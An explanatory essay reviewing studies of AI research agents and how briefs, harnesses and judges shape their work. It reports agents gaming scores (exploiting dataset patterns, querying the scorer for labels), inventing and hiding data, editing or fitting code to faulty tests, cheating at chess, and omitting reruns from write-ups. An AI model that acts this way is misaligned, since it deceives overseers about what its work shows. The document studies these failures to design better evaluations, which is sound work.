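In their study of immigration and social policy, Alizadeh and colleagues tested how much documentation an agent needs to reproduce published numbers. Claude Code and Codex tried to recompute 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan at five levels of documentation, from little more than the data and the research question to all the original materials, including the code. An exact match required the same odds ratio (a measure of effect size) and z-statistic to three decimal places, and the same number of stars for statistical significance.

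Without the code, Claude Code's exact-match rate averaged below 1%. Codex's rate was 1.1% with a description of the methods, and 39.4% with the model specification and the published results. With the code, both agents matched everything except one significance marker, which was wrong in the published table.

Of the five Codex runs behind the 39.4% figure, two matched at least 95.8% of the coefficients, while the others were mostly near zero. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the successful runs reproduced the calculation and rounding of Stata, the statistics program originally used, while the others wrote reasonable Python versions that gave slightly different numbers.

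The agents did much better on the direction and significance of each effect. With the methods alone, Claude Code got both right for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. With the model specification, both agents exceeded 91%. A person who checked only the conclusions would therefore have missed most of the differences.

Four decisions about the data appear in neither the paper nor its supplement:

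- how to treat the value 999,996, which marks a missing answer in the 1996 income data
- how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force
- how to sort each survey's education codes into the paper's three categories
- which country to leave out as the reference for the others

Each of the four decisions has more than one defensible answer, and the agents' choices changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000. The original code specifies all four, but it also specifies the calculation method and the rounding, so the experiment can't show how many mismatches the four decisions caused. Giving agents those decisions in four sentences, without the code, would show how many.

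People often leave a choice out of the specification because it seems obvious to them. An easy check is to run the agent several times and compare the sample sizes, since differences suggest that the specification left a decision open. This won't help if every run makes the same unwanted choice, so it also helps to have the agent list each decision it had to make for itself.

### A score with an unintended solution

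In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues wanted a training method that relies on a weak teacher's labels and on what the stronger model already knows. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only how many answers come out right, and the agents found several other ways to raise it:

| What the agents did | Why it defeats the purpose |
|---|---|
| Chose the most frequent answer to each mathematics problem | It exploits a pattern in this dataset |
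| Grouped code samples by the language model that wrote them, and favoured the groups with more correct code | It also exploits a pattern in this dataset |
| Wrote and ran tests on the code samples | It bypasses both the teacher and the student |
| Selected models trained with lucky seeds | The gain may not recur with new seeds |
| Used the scoring service to work out some of the correct labels | The method no longer has to predict them |

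Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts. They balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty, and collected code from several language models so that one model's style would not reveal the answers. But using several models created a new pattern, and the agents learned to tell the models apart.

The researchers didn't predict any of these solutions, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limits on submissions helped only when they were so strict that an agent got almost no feedback. The researchers chose the chat questions for the search because those were harder to exploit.

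Running tests on code isn't dishonest in itself, and it would be an excellent method if the goal were to find correct programs. It is wrong here only because the research is meant to help people supervise a more capable system, when they may have no such test, and the score doesn't reflect that purpose. One sentence in the instructions could ban running the code, but a ban on exploiting patterns in the data would be much harder to write, because legitimate training methods exploit them too.

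It is sometimes possible to close a loophole before the search starts. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ENVOPT*, had a research agent reorganise the files and tools that a second agent uses, with the aim of making the second agent cheaper to run. One easy way to cut costs would be to write the answers to the training tasks into the files. Li and colleagues therefore withheld the answer checkers from the research agent and gave it different tasks at each step. They also kept a separate validation set. If $c_k$ and $a_k$ are the second agent's cost and accuracy on that set after step $k$, and $\delta$ is the accepted loss of accuracy, the search stops and returns the previous version when

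$$c_k > c_{k-1} \quad \text{or} \quad a_k < a_{k-1} - \delta.$$

Across five benchmarks, costs on unseen tasks fell by an average of 48%, while accuracy held steady or rose. However, the rule compares each step only with the one before, so with a tolerance of one point, accuracy could fall by almost five points over five steps without stopping the search. Comparing every step with the starting accuracy $a_0$ would prevent this.

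### Tasks with no honest way to finish

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested what agents do when they cannot properly complete a research task. They wrote 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, and gave them to seven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 34.2% of the 231 runs, the result had an integrity problem.

That figure combines two outcomes. In 36 runs (15.6%), the agent committed outright misconduct, such as presenting invented data as real. In the other 43, Yang and colleagues judged the work methodologically poor but not dishonest. The worst categories, with 21 runs each, were:

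| Category | Outright misconduct | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint, such as which AI model to use | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Inventing missing data | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| Inventing missing steps in a procedure | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 19.0% | 52.3% |

In one task, Claude was given a file of sensor readings that had nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature figures for machines that weren't in the file, and issued a maintenance schedule. In another task, a Qwen model had no access to the AI service that its instructions required. It wrote a realistic imitation of the service's reply and based its report on that. Kimi was asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure. It filled in missing details, such as the centrifuge speed and a solvent, and attributed them to the literature,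 so someone following the procedure could be hurt.

Agents sometimes noticed a problem but proceeded anyway. In a task about advertising, a company set each month's budget as a share of the previous month's sales, so a simple comparison could not show whether advertising increased sales. Gemini noted this in a code comment but still reported a return of about 1,099%.

No model had problems with cherry-picking metrics or peeking at test data. Yang and colleagues infer that models have learned the familiar rules of data science but not when to stop. Each category had only three scenarios, however, so the particular tasks could also explain the difference. Some scenarios have an honest solution, such as discussing all the metrics instead of cherry-picking, although Yang and colleagues describe admitting failure as the only correct response in every scenario. They also labelled the runs themselves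 and did not measure how well the labellers agreed, so the overall rate is less informative than the individual cases.

### What happened without the pressure to finish

The instructions in these tests pushed the agents to finish. They stated that no human would answer questions, and they prohibited "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". Yang and colleagues removed this pressure and repeated the three missing-data scenarios. Each of the seven models attempted each scenario three times under both versions:

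| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Invented data without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Without pressure, the agents invented data about as often as with it but were far more likely to admit it. Among runs with invented data, the share in which the agent concealed the invention fell from 36% to 6%. All six models that invented data under pressure concealed it at least once, while only two models did so without pressure, so the improvement does not come from a single model.

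Disclosure only partly solves the problem. Across the benchmark, agents often described a limitation in one section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged, so a reader who skips to the recommendations would still rely on invented numbers.

The models were also more consistent than the averages suggest. With the pressure in place, six models invented data in every run of two scenarios. No model did so in the remaining scenario, which included a week of real electricity data. According to the run-by-run results, GPT-5.2 never invented data under either version, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that all seven models did. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the model and on how much real data the agent had.

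Yang and colleagues conclude that agents have a built-in preference for completing tasks that persists regardless of the prompt. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the milder prompt removed a ban on giving up but did not add permission to do so. The quitting tool's description still called that outcome "project failure", and the opening message still told the agent to work until the report was complete. Removing pressure was not enough to stop the inventions, but an explicit instruction to report missing data might have worked better.

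### How far can better wording go?

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested an explicit instruction of this kind on 20 programming tasks. Each task had a written description and five tests, one of which contradicted the description. The original instructions told the agent to follow the description and to pass all the tests for the task to be accepted, but not which mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the description every time and reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 runs. Five other models changed their code to fit the faulty test, or edited the test, in 88% of the runs that Ozer and Nti later used for comparison.

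They then added a short passage giving the description priority, telling the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and calling such a report "an acceptable outcome". With this passage, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279. This was an exploratory addition to the study, but the effect is far too large to be chance. The passage changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the priority or the permission mattered more.

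Setting an achievable goal can also help. In one *CheatBench* experiment (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), agents played chess on a computer where they could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt described the game as a test of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. When the prompt described it as a test of the agent's chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with 20 games per condition.

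Blunt reminders had less consistent effects. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered GPT-6 Astra's average score across the benchmark's ten categories from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. With a reminder to do its own work instead, Gemini's score rose to 79.6%.

These results don't contradict the missing-data experiment. The passage from Ozer and Nti named the exact conflict and gave the agent something else to do, whereas Yang and colleagues only removed instructions. The tasks also differ, because an agent with a faulty test can still write a correct program, but an agent with an empty file has nothing to analyse.

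Precise wording requires someone to anticipate the conflict. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents much fuller briefs for 15 open scientific problems. Each brief set out the research direction, the parts to keep fixed, the room for new ideas, the conditions for success, the required files, the rules of conduct and the computing resources. Under one rule, every number in an agent's paper had to match a recorded result. Even so, 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or contradicted the agent's records.

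The check was strict, since one failed item failed the whole submission. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of 15 problems, but it also graded all the submissions. Lee and colleagues didn't test a brief without the rules, so the rules may have helped, but they weren't enough for projects in which an agent produces hundreds of numbers over many hours.

Software can enforce some of these rules. *From FAIR to AWARE*, a 2026 paper on agents in the Earth sciences, describes agents that responded to failed downloads by filling variables with random numbers and giving those variables names that suggested real model output. The paper reports two changes. A program now scans the agents' code and blocks this pattern, which it has already done in practice. Any tool that cannot reach its real source must also return an explicit error that names what is missing, so the agent doesn't have to decide what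 to put in the gap.

### Orders never to stop

In the missing-data experiment, Yang and colleagues removed a whole block of instructions, including bans on asking questions and on giving up when data was missing. The effect of "keep going" alone is therefore unknown, and the experiment doesn't show that Karpathy's instruction in `program.md` never to stop is harmful.

The two kinds of task also differ in what the agent can do after a failure. In autoresearch, it can record a crash, discard the change and try another idea, and a night without progress still ends with a valid baseline. An agent that has to deliver one report from an empty file has no other experiment to try, so if it is told to continue, it can do little except invent something.

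Such orders exist because agents also stop too early. Lee and colleagues found that agents often ended a session with an incomplete submission. They let the agent stop, but the harness restarted it up to five times and prompted it to assess its own work, until it judged the submission complete. This relies on the agent's judgement, though, and Lee and colleagues list lenient self-checking among agents' recurring weaknesses, along with reducing the scope of the task without being asked.

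Long searches also increase the risk of cheating, because failures accumulate. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, telling the agent that it had failed repeatedly and been criticised raised cheating from 68% to 86% among three models. A threat of shutdown had no such effect. This comparison was exploratory. The planned test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was not statistically significant after correction. Zhong and colleagues saw a smaller increase in cheating, from 33% to 38%, when agents could resubmit their code after failing tests. It therefore seems sensible to tell a hill-climbing agent that most experiments will fail, and to avoid framing those failures as poor performance.

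An instruction to continue can be narrower than "never stop". It can tell the agent to record any missing input and move on to work that doesn't need it, without waiting for a reply. If no such work remains, the agent should end the session and explain why.

### Rewriting a one-line brief

Suppose a person asks an agent to "find a better learning-rate schedule". The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step, and the schedule sets how that rate rises and falls during training. All of these results would satisfy the request:

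- a schedule that wins because the agent trained the model for longer
- a schedule that beats a baseline nobody had tuned
- a lower error on the training text but a higher one on new text
- a gain that comes from a larger batch size, which the agent changed at the same time
- the luckiest of 50 runs
- a summary of papers that recommend a popular schedule, with no experiment

None of these requires the agent to break a rule, because the brief has none. Here is a version that excludes them, with invented numbers for a small language model:

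| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find a schedule that gives this model a better score than the baseline after 5,000 training steps. |
| Baseline | Raise the rate steadily for 200 steps, then lower it along a cosine curve. Use 30 runs to tune the length of the rise, the highest rate and the final rate. |
| Permitted changes | Change only the function that sets the learning rate. Keep the model, data, batch size and optimizer fixed. |
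| Metric | Bits per byte on the validation text. Lower is better. |
| Budget | Use at most 30 runs to search for a new schedule. Crashed runs count. Log every run. |
| Held-out test | Submit one schedule. The harness will train it and the tuned baseline with ten new seeds each, and score both on text you have not seen. Success is an average improvement of at least 0.005. |
| Conflicts | If a rule prevents a better score, follow the rule and describe the conflict. |
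| Failure | If you use the whole budget without finding a better schedule, report that. It is an acceptable result. If data or equipment is missing, do not invent a substitute. Name what is missing and end the session. |

The threshold of 0.005 has to be large compared with the random variation between runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and each schedule gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

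$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.004$ and one run each, the standard error is about 0.0057, so a schedule no better than the baseline would pass about 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.0018 and the chance of a false success to about 0.3%. A real improvement of 0.005 would still pass just half the time, while one of 0.0075 would pass about 92% of the time. The person should therefore set the threshold somewhat below the smallest improvement worth having.

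An agent that is allowed to report failure might give up too soon, so the brief requires it to use the whole search budget first. The evidence suggests this risk is modest. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person, performance on the solvable tasks fell only slightly.

The harness should enforce the run limit, prevent the agent from accessing the test text and block changes outside the one function. But it can't determine how widely the schedule has to work. The goal in this brief is an improvement on one model after 5,000 steps, and a schedule that passes may do worse on a larger model or in a longer run. If the person wants the schedule to work in those cases too, the held-out test has to include them.

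## Can a research goal be specified when no score captures it?

The learning-rate brief can end in a clear verdict because the harness can train both schedules and compare two numbers. No such comparison tells a person why the better schedule works, or whether the question deserved a week of computing time. Most research projects raise questions of both sorts:

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
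| Does this schedule lower the error on unseen text? | A held-out test |
| Is this proof valid? | A proof assistant, a program that checks every step |
| Does the proposed mechanism explain the gain? | More experiments, chosen by someone who knows the rival explanations |
| Do six failed attempts show that no method can work? | Judgement about how much the attempts covered |
| Was the question worth asking? | Expert judgement, and sometimes years of later work |

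Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that an agent can't hill-climb to a good set of hypotheses or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question. They tested how agents handle such work when the instructions contain a question but no metric.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues took the questions from two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question without access to the original paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

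The authors formulated the questions without hinting at a promising approach:

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can people break a language model's persona into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights? | Can a detector raise an alarm when a prediction model for tables becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data? |
| Required results | A method for shifting behaviour, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour the agent had not trained | A design, a theoretical justification and an empirical validation |
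| Main restriction | Change weights, not the model's internal activity | The method must exploit something special about this type of model |

The other instructions were the same for both. The agent had to produce a paper worthy of a top conference and was told that its reviewers would use the NeurIPS criteria. It had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, separate credits for graphics processors, and access to the open web. It had to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) rated the exploration sufficient. It also had to get reviews from a subagent and three outside AI tools, and keep to the page limit.

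The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Both reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a stronger case.

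The agents' problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The tables agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

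Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, when it still had nearly 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with real changes to test its detector on, but its experiments were again too small and its paper had no new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The original teams had months and far more computing time, although the agents left much of their budget unused and the main objections were to their reasoning, not the quantity of work. Newer models may do better, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving quickly.

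### What the instructions could have added

In some of these failures, the agents broke rules that a harness could have enforced. Both papers ran over the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given. The 48-hour rule did not keep the agents exploring because a subagent could grant an exception. A strict rule would have kept them exploring longer, but they might have spent the extra time on more small tests of the same ideas.

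A more useful addition would be to state what evidence each possible answer needs. The tables brief described the detector in detail but did not say when an agent could conclude that none exists. It also gave the agent no way to abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have pushed it towards a paper about negative results. A person could add something like this:

- A negative answer must hold on several datasets with real changes, and a control must show that the tests could have detected a working signal.
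- If every approach fails, start a subagent that has not seen the failures and ask it for different approaches.
- If the evidence supports neither answer, report what remains open.

The agents could already start subagents that had no record of earlier failures, but they rarely used them to start over. Nobody has tested whether these three instructions would help. Someone would still have to judge whether the datasets were varied enough, but the instructions would specify what the agent had to show before giving up.

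### A score that still needed a judge

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a research task with a numerical score. The research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a novel post-training technique (a way to improve a language model after its initial training) that beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

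Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The part of Sol's method that counted as a legitimate improvement achieved 15% at similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

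Both agents overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also wrote at length about mechanisms that contributed little, while barely acknowledging the existing methods behind them.

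A benchmark score can be correct while the research claim is wrong, because the benchmark does not show whether the method is new or whether the claimed mechanism caused the gain. It is easy to specify a test of the mechanism: the agent removes it, trains again with the same number of runs, and reports the difference. Novelty is harder to specify, because someone has to know the earlier work and decide how close is too close.

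Newer models did not match SDPO either, though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several negative results. The task tested execution as well as invention, so a lack of ideas alone cannot explain the failures. The comparison was also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and human ideas that failed were not included.

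### Letting the agent choose the question

A person can also leave the choice of question to the agent. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gives the agent only a broad research area, described in one or two sentences. The agent, which runs on GPT-6.1 Sol, proposes candidate questions, picks one, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper.

Those one or two sentences mattered. Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs, and the topics changed with them:

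| What the instructions set | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|
| No area | 2, both in mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, written for future AI research agents | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, written for people in the field | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Document retrieval |
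| No fixed field, with a hint towards societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |

These were not controlled comparisons, because other instructions also changed and, in some cases, the model did too, although the last two rows used the same model. An agent may also take its topic from details that nobody meant as suggestions. In one run, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage or caching, topics that resembled the run's own resource limits. The later instructions told the agent not to draw ideas from those limits.

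The final version has a procedure for finding questions. The agent lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, works out what each allows people to do, and looks for fields where that would let someone make a judgement they could not make before. It writes at least 12 questions and drops those whose answer follows from definitions, those that do not need the technology, and those with no public data to check the AI's judgements against. A different model then criticises the best five once, without seeing the agent's ranking. The agent decides which criticisms to accept.

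A model from another family reviews the finished study by rerunning it from its records, then gives the agent one critique and two hours to respond. In every run, the critique changed how the agent measured or compared something, and the agent fixed problems of interpretation that the reviewer had found.

Fujimura froze the instructions and reported five runs in a row, so nobody could pick out the best papers. The first run was a pilot, though, and Fujimura decided to count it only after seeing three of the later results. All five runs produced a complete paper. AI reviewers from two further model families read only the papers and rated them at or near the level of a conference workshop, which usually has a lower bar than the main conference. The reliability of these ratings depends on how well AI models judge research.

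Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, used much simpler instructions. They gave groups of coding agents a scope, anywhere from a narrow topic to a whole field, plus papers, tools and permission to get more. The standing instruction was to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. The prompts contained no scientific ideas, but they did set a process in which a fresh agent reviews every result and the agents verify by proof or computation where possible.

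Within weeks, the agents had written up many results, some as full draft papers and some as formal proofs. The work covered five fields, including optimization, thermodynamics and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira judged the output themselves and estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant verified several results. They do not claim that everything is correct or new.

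This looks far more successful than the two rejected papers, but the goals were different. A swarm with a broad scope can drop a hard problem and work on one it can solve, and any correct and useful result counts as progress, whereas the agents of Kirgis and colleagues had to answer one specific question. Theory also offers better checks, because a proof assistant can show that a result is correct, although not that it is new or useful.

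With such a check, even a one-line request can be enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how, in August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. The hypothesis predicts that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude raised the share proved to lie there from about 42% to more than 66%. Mathematicians read the argument, and a proof assistant checked it. The request named a famous problem, so nobody had to judge whether the question was worthwhile.

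### What can stand in for a score?

A rubric splits one large judgement into smaller ones. Epoch AI wrote rubrics for tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. Such a score can mislead if the lost points reflect a flaw that ruins the plan.

Rubrics work best when the answer is already known. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) removes a figure from a published paper and has an agent recreate it by running the experiments. A judge that can see the original figure scores the attempt against a rubric written for that task, but an open question has no original for the judge to consult.

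Keeping the rubric secret offers limited protection if the agent can submit many times. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to work out a judge's preferences from its scores alone, and frontier models did better the more scores they could request. A research agent isn't assigned this task, but it gets the same kind of information if it revises its paper after every review, and it may learn to please the reviewer without improving the research.

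AI reviewers have a mixed record. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. It also mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own.

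Because both papers were bad, these reviews can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a better test because it asks a model to choose between two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

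Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, also found two other new models near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, so this kind of judgement does not seem to come with general ability. Choosing between two proposals may be harder than reviewing a finished study, where the reviewer can check numbers and rerun code.

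Human experts are the usual standard, but they disagree too. Kirgis and colleagues point to two NeurIPS experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Researchers who have written an unpublished paper know its question unusually well, but they need days for one review and may favour their own answer.

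Another substitute is agreement with what human researchers decided. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, took 152 papers that the ICLR conference had selected for talks and turned each into three tasks. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to propose an idea from the paper's references, design experiments for the paper's idea, and write a paper from its findings. A model then compared the output with a checklist drawn from the original, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

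| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Idea, best attempt per paper | 0.29 |
| Idea, all attempts | 0.15 |
| Experiment design | 0.36 |
| Writing the paper | 0.65 |

Agreement fell as the task specified less. The agent often identified the general problem but missed both the gap in earlier work and the method. A model classified 78% of the agent's ideas as combining elements of the papers the agent had been given. Sonnet 4.5 is an old model, chosen so that the papers could not have been in its training data.

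The measure penalises originality as much as poor judgement, because a good researcher might have used the same references to reach a different idea. It is more useful for finding out what a specification leaves open than for judging ideas. When Si and colleagues narrowed the research direction step by step, without revealing the problem or method, the agent's ideas moved closer to the human ones. Some of that is automatic, since a narrower topic leaves fewer ideas to choose from. In the weak-to-strong study, vague directions worked better than specific ideas, but there the agents could test everything against a score and had no human answer to match.

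The checklist agreed with human ratings somewhat better than a single AI judge did. For ideas, its correlation with human ratings was 0.70, compared with at most 0.62 for the judge. This advantage is uncertain because that comparison used only 20 examples and Si and colleagues chose the checklist's weights to fit human ratings.

### When errors get past the judge

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment research is dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. A short calculation shows why more reviewing may not solve this. Let $q$ be the share of results that are sound, $s$ the probability that a judge accepts a sound result and $f$ the probability that the judge accepts a flawed one. The share of accepted results that are flawed is then

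$$\frac{(1-q)f}{qs + (1-q)f}.$$

Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 20 are sound, and a judge accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. The judge accepts 16 of each, so half of the accepted results are wrong. If a second judge is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, only 20% of the results both judges accept are wrong. If the second judge has the same blind spots and accepts the same 32 results, half are still wrong. People trained in the same field, or models trained on the same text, may well share blind spots.

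The persona experiment gives this concern some support, since most of the analyses passed expert review even though the reviewers could not see how an assigned belief had influenced the work. The reviewers in the Epoch AI and NeurIPS tests caught the main problems, but Epoch AI had the training records and a known method for comparison, and the NeurIPS authors had spent months on the same questions. Neither test measured how often a flawed result gets past reviewers. In alignment research, a missed flaw could lead a company to release a dangerous model because it relied on a mistaken finding that the model is safe.

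Wen and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their weak-to-strong study. If agents can propose and test ideas with few resources, the human task becomes designing evaluations that the agents can optimise without exploiting them. People would then use their judgement mostly before the search, to design a few tests, instead of afterwards, to assess hundreds of papers.

The study of ten alignment failures by Chen and colleagues partly supports this. It turned vague aims such as "less deceptive" into sets of benchmarks, and the winning methods carried over to other tests. But in the weak-to-strong study itself, agents kept finding loopholes its designers had not foreseen.

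Designing evaluations therefore moves the judgement to an earlier stage and makes it matter more, because a mistake in the test affects every method the agents select with it. This approach also works only for failures that someone has already noticed and described, and deciding what to look for is the sort of open question on which the agents did poorly.

Agents may not be much help with the design either. When Si and colleagues compared ideas by type of paper, agreement with the human researchers was 0.49 for empirical analyses, 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for benchmarks and evaluations. Each figure comes from 20 papers and the same older model, and a benchmark that differs from the researchers' is not necessarily worse.

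The approach Wen and colleagues propose lets people test an evaluation before agents start to optimise it. They can run it on a model with a known fault, a fix known to be superficial and a fix known to work, then check whether the scores are in the right order. They can test a human or AI reviewer in the same way, by mixing papers with planted errors among sound ones and counting how many of each the reviewer accepts. Those counts would give estimates of $s$ and $f$, at least for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.
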